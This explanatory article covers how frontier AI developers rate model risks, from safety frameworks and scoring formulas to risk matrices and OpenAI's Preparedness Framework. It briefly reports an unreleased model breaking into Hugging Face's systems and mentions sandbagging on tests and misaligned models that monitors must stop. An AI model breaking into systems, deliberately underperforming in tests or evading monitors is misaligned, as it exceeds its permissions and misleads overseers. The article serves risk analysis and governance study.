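# How AI developers rate the risks of frontier models: methods, disagreement between raters, and incentives

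## What a risk rating is and what depends on it

A risk rating is a number, level or phrase that expresses how large someone judges a risk to be. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have used such ratings for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, have also been rating the risks of their own models. They want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and whether it could take over much of the research needed to build its successors.

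Each developer sets out the rules for making and acting on these judgments in a safety framework, a policy that it writes, publishes and can revise. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) gives the date of every public version. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

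The frameworks govern deployment, security and further training. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, found that all twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployed models. Eleven include measures against theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Legislators have also begun to rely on these documents. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send theirs to the AI Office.

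### Severity, likelihood and mitigation

One risk that developers rate is that a model could coach a novice, meaning someone with an undergraduate science degree but no laboratory career, through making a pathogen. Of the frameworks on METR's list, only Cohere's omits biological weapons.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. For an outbreak, that means how many people it would kill or injure and how much it would cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated period and under stated conditions. A likelihood of "one in a thousand" means little unless the rater specifies both, for example the first year after release, with the model open to anyone who pays for it.

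ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, defines *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The more general ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. The medical-device definition is more useful for a pathogen. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions and finds that AI developers tend not to state their own.

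Some invented figures show how the terms fit together. Suppose the raters think an outbreak would kill 5,000 people, and that without any safeguards the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in its first year. These two figures describe the *initial risk*, and their product is five expected deaths. The developer then trains the model to refuse requests that could help cause an outbreak, filters its answers and opens its advanced biology features only to laboratories it has checked. Each of these is a *mitigation*, a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Suppose they cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. The risk that remains, half an expected death, is the *residual risk*. These mitigations all reduce likelihood, so the raters would still expect an outbreak to kill 5,000 people. A vaccine stockpile would reduce severity, but that is mostly outside an AI company's control.

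Two raters can agree entirely about the model and still differ by a factor of ten on the residual risk, because one trusts the filter and the other expects someone to get around it.

Ratings can also differ because they use different baselines, even when the model gives a novice the same help. OpenAI defines its threshold for biological help relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much harm a model would add to a world without generative AI. Meta, in its 2025 framework, asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matches what a rival already sells would seem not to meet that standard.

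### Three things called ratings

Raters hand over their judgment in different forms, and people call all of them ratings.

A *numerical score* puts the risk on a scale or states it as a probability or an expected loss, such as the half a death above. It leaves out how unsure the raters were and which chain of events they had in mind. Half an expected death could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5,000 people or an even chance of losing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that scores are easier to compare and add up, but warns that they can leave out uncertainty and look more precise than they are, particularly when a company uses them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

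A *capability level* describes what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CBRN-3" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) both describe a model that gives real help to people with basic technical training. A level doesn't cover how many of those people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill.

A *verbal judgment*, such as "very low" or "acceptable", can be about the harm itself, but it doesn't give the range of probabilities the rater means. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

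These are easy to confuse. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical "risk levels", but its entry for a high level in the biological domain describes only what the model can do for an expert or a moderately skilled person. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework tracked levels before and after mitigation, while its 2025 revision has capability thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the EU's Code of Practice lets developers express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate form.

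### What follows from a rating

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model rated High, and during development for a model rated Critical. In the pathogen case, if the raters put the model just above the High threshold, OpenAI couldn't release it until its safeguards were sufficient, but the framework wouldn't require those safeguards if they put it just below.

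A risk rating also affects who must agree. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a named executive, and the chief executive decided together whether certain safeguards were sufficient. They shared the plans with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and, above it, a committee of directors. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before outsiders get access.

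A rating can stop work even before it is final. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that early tests of Astra, an unreleased model, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company still paused all activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Later that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the Astra and cyber research was still on hold, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run had yet to start. These later delays are harder to attribute entirely to the rating. In July another unreleased OpenAI model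 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI described the new measures as a response to more than one thing.

Developers also change what a rating triggers when they revise their frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework ruled out external release for a model that reached the high threshold. Since April 2026, Meta may deploy such a model if validated mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. By October 2024, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". The February 2026 version commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

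These examples come from Zhu, who traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu, so the percentage warrants some caution. Anyone can compare the wording of the Meta and Anthropic clauses directly.

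### Unpublished scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for the estimates of severity and likelihood behind the ratings in all twelve frameworks. Their review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, revised in March 2026, comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

The reviewers drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving a written reason and the passages they relied on, for a total of 780 scores. One researcher scored three of the parts and a second scored governance. Two others then checked everything for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until little disagreement remained. They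 read only the frameworks, not research papers or the cards that developers publish with individual models, because they wanted standing commitments rather than reports of what a company did once.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% in the part on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest such score among the four parts.

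The reviewers found that no developer publishes severity or probability scores for its risk models. A risk model is an account of the steps by which a capability leads to harm. For example, a novice asks for help, receives a protocol, obtains the materials, and so on. The only risk model the reviewers found in any framework was xAI's, which sets out five steps for designing a biological or chemical weapon. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of kinds of harm, from low to very high, but does not rate any such sequence of steps. NVIDIA has a scoring formula but does not seem to apply it to particular scenarios.

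No company states the largest risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm, and xAI's framework specifies more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but a reader can't tell from either document whether a one in a hundred chance of such harm would be too much. Companies may soon need to know this themselves, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

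The percentages are best read as one group's judgment. The criteria follow a risk-management scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the reviewers, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Meta scored 21% in this review but 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard with a wider scope. The finding that scores are absent is more reliable, because it hardly depends on how anyone distinguishes "partially" met criteria from "moderately" met ones. But a company could still work out such scores without publishing them, or publish them in a document that the reviewers didn't include.

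Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found the same gap in their Oxford memo of October 2025, which compared the frameworks of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with international risk management standards. The standards require an analysis to end in statements about likelihood and severity. The developers tend to go from a test result to a capability threshold, and from the threshold to a safeguard, and leave the step to likelihood and severity implicit.

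Suppose a trial shows that novices with the model get further through a laboratory protocol than novices without it. To get from that result to the probability of an outbreak, someone has to estimate how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials, whether skill at the test carries over to the rest of the work, and whether the police would catch them first. The memo also found it unclear how developers combine the results of several tests, or whether a given tier in one domain represents as much risk as the same tier in another. Aviation engineers, by contrast, work to a stated limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

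Ziosi and her co-authors acknowledge that developers may do some of this work internally. Three of these authors, including Campos, belong to SaferAI, so the memo and the review are not fully independent sources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a related criticism, that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

OpenAI has since moved furthest toward numerical risk ratings, at least by its own account. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework states that the company currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cyber offence and for loss of control, but it gives no figures with this statement. Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit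 determinations of risk acceptability" and in April 2026 added a further set of capability levels, which makes its scale finer but still does not produce a score. xAI moved in the opposite direction in June 2026, when it replaced a numerical limit on how often its models may give dishonest answers in a test with a criterion in words.

It is unclear whether any developer has published its scores since the review. OpenAI's statement establishes only that one company makes the estimates. If a company doesn't publish its estimates, outsiders can see which level a model reached and which safeguards followed, but they have to guess the probability it estimated in between.

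## Scores built from severity and likelihood

NVIDIA publishes a formula that turns a hazard's severity and likelihood into a single number. Outsiders can't see the scores its engineers assign, but they can use the formula to score and rank hazards themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which has applied since August 2025, when NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models. The method grew out of the company's work on ordinary products, so the same scale has to fit both a camera that counts stock and a model that could help someone design a weapon.

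### A first rating from 1 to 5

The preliminary assessment takes place while a team is still designing a product. The team rates the model on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. The highest of these ratings becomes the model risk (MR) level, which determines how much oversight the product gets.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
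| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, machine translation | Answers requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document mitigations, with periodic reviews |
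| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by a business unit leader |
| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

A model that counts stock in a shop gets a rating of MR1. A model that recognises surgical instruments in a hospital does a similar task but gets MR3, because a mistake could hurt a patient. A frontier model gets MR5 whatever its use, because nobody can list in advance everything it can do.

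Taking the highest rating is cautious and only requires the team to know which of two levels is higher. But the team has to assume that a 3 for use is about as serious as a 3 for autonomy. The rule also discards information, because a model that reaches 3 on one criterion gets the same level as a model that reaches 3 on all of them.

Ordinary mitigations can't lower a model's risk level, but restricting its use can. For example, the part of a self-driving car that perceives the road stays at MR3 even if it never makes a mistake. But a team can bring an MR5 model down to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then using technical means to confine it to those conditions. A business unit leader, rather than an independent committee, can then approve the model, which gives the team a reason to prefer the lower level.

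Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such simple categories have known reliability problems, but still consider them a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power that went into a model.

### A hazard score from 1 to 64

In the detailed assessment, the team describes the product and the conditions it will work in, lists the possible hazards and scores each one:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

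| Factor | Measure | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Severity | Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Observability | Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detected 0.5 |
| Observability | Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

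Each bracket comes to between 1 and 4, so scores run from 1 to 64.

A rater might give the outbreak from the previous section, which would kill 5,000 people, a very low probability (1), and judge the harm permanent (2) and rapid in onset (1), and the misuse hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score would be 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 9. For a shop's chatbot that keeps inventing discounts, the probability is high (4), and the fault is intermittent (1), immediate (2), hard to detect (1) and spread uniformly over customers (1), so the score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 24.

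Another rater could defend different values for either hazard, but as long as the outbreak's probability is "very low", it can't score more than 16, however bad it would be. A high-probability hazard needs only the middle value on every other measure to reach 16.

The formula ranks the chatbot above the outbreak partly because it leaves out the number of people harmed. Severity is only duration plus speed of onset, so the outbreak scores 9 whether it would kill five people or five million. NVIDIA may have chosen these measures to compare risks to safety with risks to its other principles for trustworthy AI. Duration and speed of onset can be rated for a privacy breach as well as a physical injury, while a death toll applies only to physical harm.

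The formula can also give the same score to very different hazards. A chatbot that often drifts off topic in long conversations would score 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, because the problem is frequent but transient, gradual, easy to detect and confined to one kind of use. A robot arm with a very low probability of killing a worker would score 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, because the harm would be permanent and instantaneous but easy to detect and confined to one workstation.

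Simkin and colleagues give one worked example, but its numbers can't come from their own table. In the example, someone prompts a model into producing disinformation, and the initial risk is 49. Three controls reduce it to 5: blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. No combination of values in the table gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and the next one up is 64.

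Starting from 48, these controls can lower the score to 5 only if the likelihood falls from "high" to "very low". For example, 4 × 3 × 4 could become 1 × 2 × 2.5. If blocking prompts reduced the likelihood only to "low", the residual score could not fall below 7.5. The table is a template, so 49 and 5 may be placeholders. However, this is the only hazard that the document scores, and the example includes no evidence of how well the prompt filter works, although most of the reduction depends on it.

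The watermark lowers the score even if the disinformation reaches just as many people. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, makes a similar objection to failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies several ratings, including one for detectability, into a "risk priority number". He argues that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it smaller. In NVIDIA's defence, detection does help when someone acts on it in time, for instance when a social network removes watermarked posts. But the benefit would then be that fewer people see the posts, and the formula doesn't include how many people are reached.

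### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

NVIDIA's frequency ratings form an ordinal scale, one whose steps have an order but no known distance between them, as with school grades. A "medium" probability, scored 3, is higher than a "low" one, scored 2, but nothing in the table shows that it is one and a half times as high, as multiplying the scores assumes. Multiplication makes sense for quantities with true ratios, such as weights (four kilograms is twice two kilograms) and probabilities.

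Changing the numbers assigned to the probability levels can change which hazard ranks first, even if the levels stay in the same order and nothing new is learned about either hazard. Suppose hazard A has a medium probability and its two brackets multiply to 4, while hazard B has a low probability and its brackets multiply to 7.5. NVIDIA numbers the four probability levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, so A scores 3 × 4 = 12, B scores 2 × 7.5 = 15, and B ranks first. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, A would score 4 × 4 = 16, B would still score 15, and A would rank first.

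Simkin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the exact size of an individual risk offers little insight, because people perceive risk differently, and that understanding relative levels across models and kinds of risk is far more valuable. But the relative levels changed when A and B swapped places.

The numbers also understate differences in likelihood. "High" counts for only four times as much as "very low", but if "high" meant a 1 in 10 chance and "very low" meant 1 in 10,000, it would be a thousand times as likely. A rater could reasonably call the outbreak's probability "very low" both before and after the previous section's mitigations, so a tenfold reduction in expected deaths might not change the frequency rating.

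Adding ranks has the same flaw. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets a severity score of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while an intermittent harm that strikes instantly gets 1 + 2 = 3. The permanent harm scores lower only because it develops more slowly.

Giving each category explicit limits helps, but the scores can still rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half-year. On his scale, a leak of 0.1 to 1 litre has an impact of 2, and anything over 10 litres has an impact of 4. A weekly event has a frequency of 3, and he gives the plane's leak a frequency of 1. The car therefore scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, even though the car loses 26 litres a year and the plane 200. (Krisper miscalculates the car's loss as about 100 litres, but the plane is worse either way.) Much of the error comes from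 the top impact category, which has no upper limit, so the plane would still score 4 for impact if it leaked 10,000 litres at a time.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the formula and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A rater picks a row and a column, and the cell where they meet gives the priority, often as a colour from green to red.

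Suppose one cell of a risk matrix covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from $1 million to $100 million. Expected losses within that cell range from $10,000 to $10 million, yet the matrix gives every hazard in it the same priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression". He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

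A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox based on a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. Each small spill counts as negligible, so the first machine's overall risk is medium. The larger spill counts as marginal or critical, so the second machine's is high. But the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

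Cox also shows that a matrix can even do worse than chance when the more likely hazards are the less severe ones. Suppose a company draws its lines at a 50% probability and a $50 million loss. It rates a hazard as medium risk if it falls above one line and below the other, and as low risk if it falls below both.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
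| A | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| B | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| C | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

The only hazard rated low has the largest expected loss, so a company would do better by treating hazards in random order than by starting with those rated medium. AI products may well fit this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and catastrophes, if they happen at all, should be rare.

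More information about a hazard doesn't always settle which cell of a risk matrix it belongs in. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) imagines a decision-maker who has a full probability distribution for the cost of earthquakes over the next twenty years. Wall tried three plausible ways of dividing costs and probabilities into categories. Each left two cells to choose from, because the possible costs spread over more than one column. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore pick different cells given the same distribution.

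The critics disagree about what should replace the matrix. Krisper wants raters to estimate real probabilities and losses, with ranges for their uncertainty, and to calculate risk from those. Wall would also use a quantitative model, but he argues that even an accurate product of probability and loss isn't a full measure of risk, because it leaves out how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. A government might reasonably spend more to prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths than a 1 in 2 chance of one death, although both have the same expected loss.

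Organisations also make avoidable mistakes with matrices. *Risk management*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes a review of oil industry papers. Most of the papers contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells, which require action, represented smaller risks than some yellow cells, which mostly call for monitoring.

Defenders of risk matrices usually say they are only meant for sorting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for screening, to help decide which issues to treat first. A company with hundreds of products can't model every hazard in detail, and a rough sort is better than giving a model that counts stock the same scrutiny as one used in surgery. Even Cox wants matrices used cautiously and explained carefully, rather than banned.

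This is a good defence of NVIDIA's preliminary rating, which uses only the order of the levels and where a mistake mostly leads to too much or too little review. It is a weaker defence of the score from 1 to 64, which NVIDIA uses to judge how much a mitigation has achieved and to weigh different kinds of risk against each other. Those uses require more than a rough sort. A screening tool also has to pick out rare catastrophes, which this formula tends to place below frequent nuisances.

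### Bands with real quantities behind them

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, keeps the matrix but uses actual quantities for its axes. It adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident by tracing the sequence of events that would cause it.

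Assessors first go through a structured list of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could harm. They write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to the harm. They give each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points such as deaths and economic or environmental damage. They also choose one of nine likelihood levels for a stated period. The highest level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Instead of multiplying ranks, assessors use a table to convert each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

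To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply probabilities rather than scores. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous biological capability, a 1% chance that someone would then misuse it during the period being assessed, and a 2% chance that the misuse would cause an outbreak. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. If a critic thinks the 1% should be 10%, both sides can see that the result rises to 1 in 1,000.

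Assessors can use test results to estimate a particular step in the calculation. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would get past it, depending on how closely the test resembles real use. Because the severity levels refer to deaths, an outbreak that kills 5,000 people should rate higher than one that kills five.

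The table of risk levels is still a risk matrix, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, so some of Cox's objections apply to it. An even chance and a 1 in 10 chance can fall in the same band, and only six severity levels cover everything from marginal harm to global catastrophe. The bands are wide on purpose, because a precise probability for an unprecedented event would imply more knowledge than anyone has. Wisakanto and colleagues also concede that people distinguish poorly between very small probabilities, that the examples in the tables could anchor assessors' judgments, and that a second assessment might not reproduce the results exactly. Their spreadsheet tool was still an alpha version in its first user tests.

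It also takes much more work than NVIDIA's formula. Assessors have to record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning for every scenario. Shorter versions exist, but a thorough assessment requires specialists and time that a company may not have for each product.

When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the final rating uses the highest remaining estimate. The report also takes the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of system characteristics. Using the maximum prevents averaging from hiding a serious risk. However, a system assessed thoroughly may look more dangerous than an identical one assessed quickly, because extra scenarios can raise the maximum but never lower it.

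## Capability levels and the judgment behind them

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company can rate a model and release it without anyone writing down a probability. OpenAI set the level of severity in advance, when it defined severe harm. Testers then find out what the model can do. Likelihood matters at the last step, when a committee judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm.

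An outbreak that would kill 5,000 people counts as severe however unlikely it is. To see whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology, testers check whether it gives novices meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Nobody has to consider who would try, or whether they would get past the filters, until after that. In the earlier example, the safeguards cut the yearly chance of an outbreak to 1 in 10,000. If one committee member believes that figure and another thinks the chance is still about 1 in 2,000, both could call the risk sufficiently minimized, and nothing in the framework would show that either was wrong.

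Capability is a good starting point because a laboratory can test whether novices do better with a model's help, whereas nobody has a record of AI-assisted outbreaks from which to estimate a rate. A company can also run such tests before release, while it still has time to add safeguards. The likelihood of harm remains uncertain, and the committee has to deal with that uncertainty when it decides what "sufficiently" means.

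### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the level in OpenAI's definition.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
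- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The requirement that risks be measurable can exclude plausible and severe ones that nobody knows how to test for yet. OpenAI puts some of these risks in a separate group for further research. The group includes nuclear weapons, which the company says it can't fully study outside a classified setting, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Risks in this group have no High or Critical thresholds, but they can lead to extra precautions for a model that crosses a threshold in another category.

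OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying that the risk did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society also has to respond, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model, whose response called it coherent but unconvincing and recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well, because a campaign that changes people's minds usually takes time and others can answer it. But slow harms can also kill thousands of people, so this is as much a reason to doubt the criterion as to drop the risk.

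### Two thresholds instead of four levels

A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, produces a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
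| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

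Unlike thresholds that start by fixing the severity of harm, the self-improvement thresholds describe how fast research would go, which a reader can't convert into deaths or dollars. OpenAI's concern is indirect. Research could speed up so much that its staff would fail to notice and control new dangers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a scorecard that rated each risk category low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigation. The company could deploy a model whose score after mitigation was medium or lower, so low and medium led to the same decision. OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" in 2025, explaining that they had played no operational part in its preparedness work.

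It also stopped repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a biology test, but its score doesn't show what a patient attacker could get out of it. The newer framework therefore keeps the capability rating separate from the assessment of the safeguards.

Before the company removed the lower levels, a model's move from low to medium gave outsiders some warning that its successor might reach high. With only two thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a model is far below High or just below it unless the company explains how close it came.

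### From test scores to a recommendation

Testing begins with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker might do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

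The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities. It makes a "holistic judgment" that considers more than the scores, including how far it trusts the tests.

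If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to particular safeguards, and choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works. For misuse, they can argue that attackers won't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Staff also have to consider a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own against its developer's intentions. They might argue that it can't act alone or that the monitors would stop it.

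The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Its recommendations are supposed to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but objected that it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide and so isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI does tell its staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so numbers may well exist inside the company, but the framework doesn't fix those thresholds or give a rule for combining them. A filter that stops 95% of test attacks and a monitor that catches 90% would together let through 0.5% if they failed independently, but far more could get through if the same trick defeated both.

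OpenAI may also relax its safeguard standard if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its standard, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once attackers can use another developer's model. A model that failed the standard could therefore pass it after a competitor's release, with no change to the model or its safeguards.

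### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and controls the resources for the safeguards the group recommends.

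The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand, so a reversal could come after people have started using the model. Employees can't block a release, but they can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

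Coggins, Saeri and colleagues examined these powers in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They used affordance analysis to identify what the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and under what conditions. They concluded that it lets the chief executive deploy models with highly dangerous capabilities, even though other passages appear to require sufficient safeguards before deployment.

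OpenAI's wording supports the analysis. A High model "must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but the person who wants to release it can also be the one who decides that they are sufficient. However, the analysis examines what the rules permit, so it can't show how OpenAI's leaders use that discretion. Giving one identifiable person the responsibility also has some merit, especially when a danger develops quickly. The case for doing so would be stronger if leadership needed the board's agreement to reject the safety group's advice.

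It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who supply the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Ratings given as a precaution

OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the model as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

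OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes a decision about Astra that the company had made the night before, after a few days of tests. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at the High level, but OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company therefore tightened security and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted as an agent.

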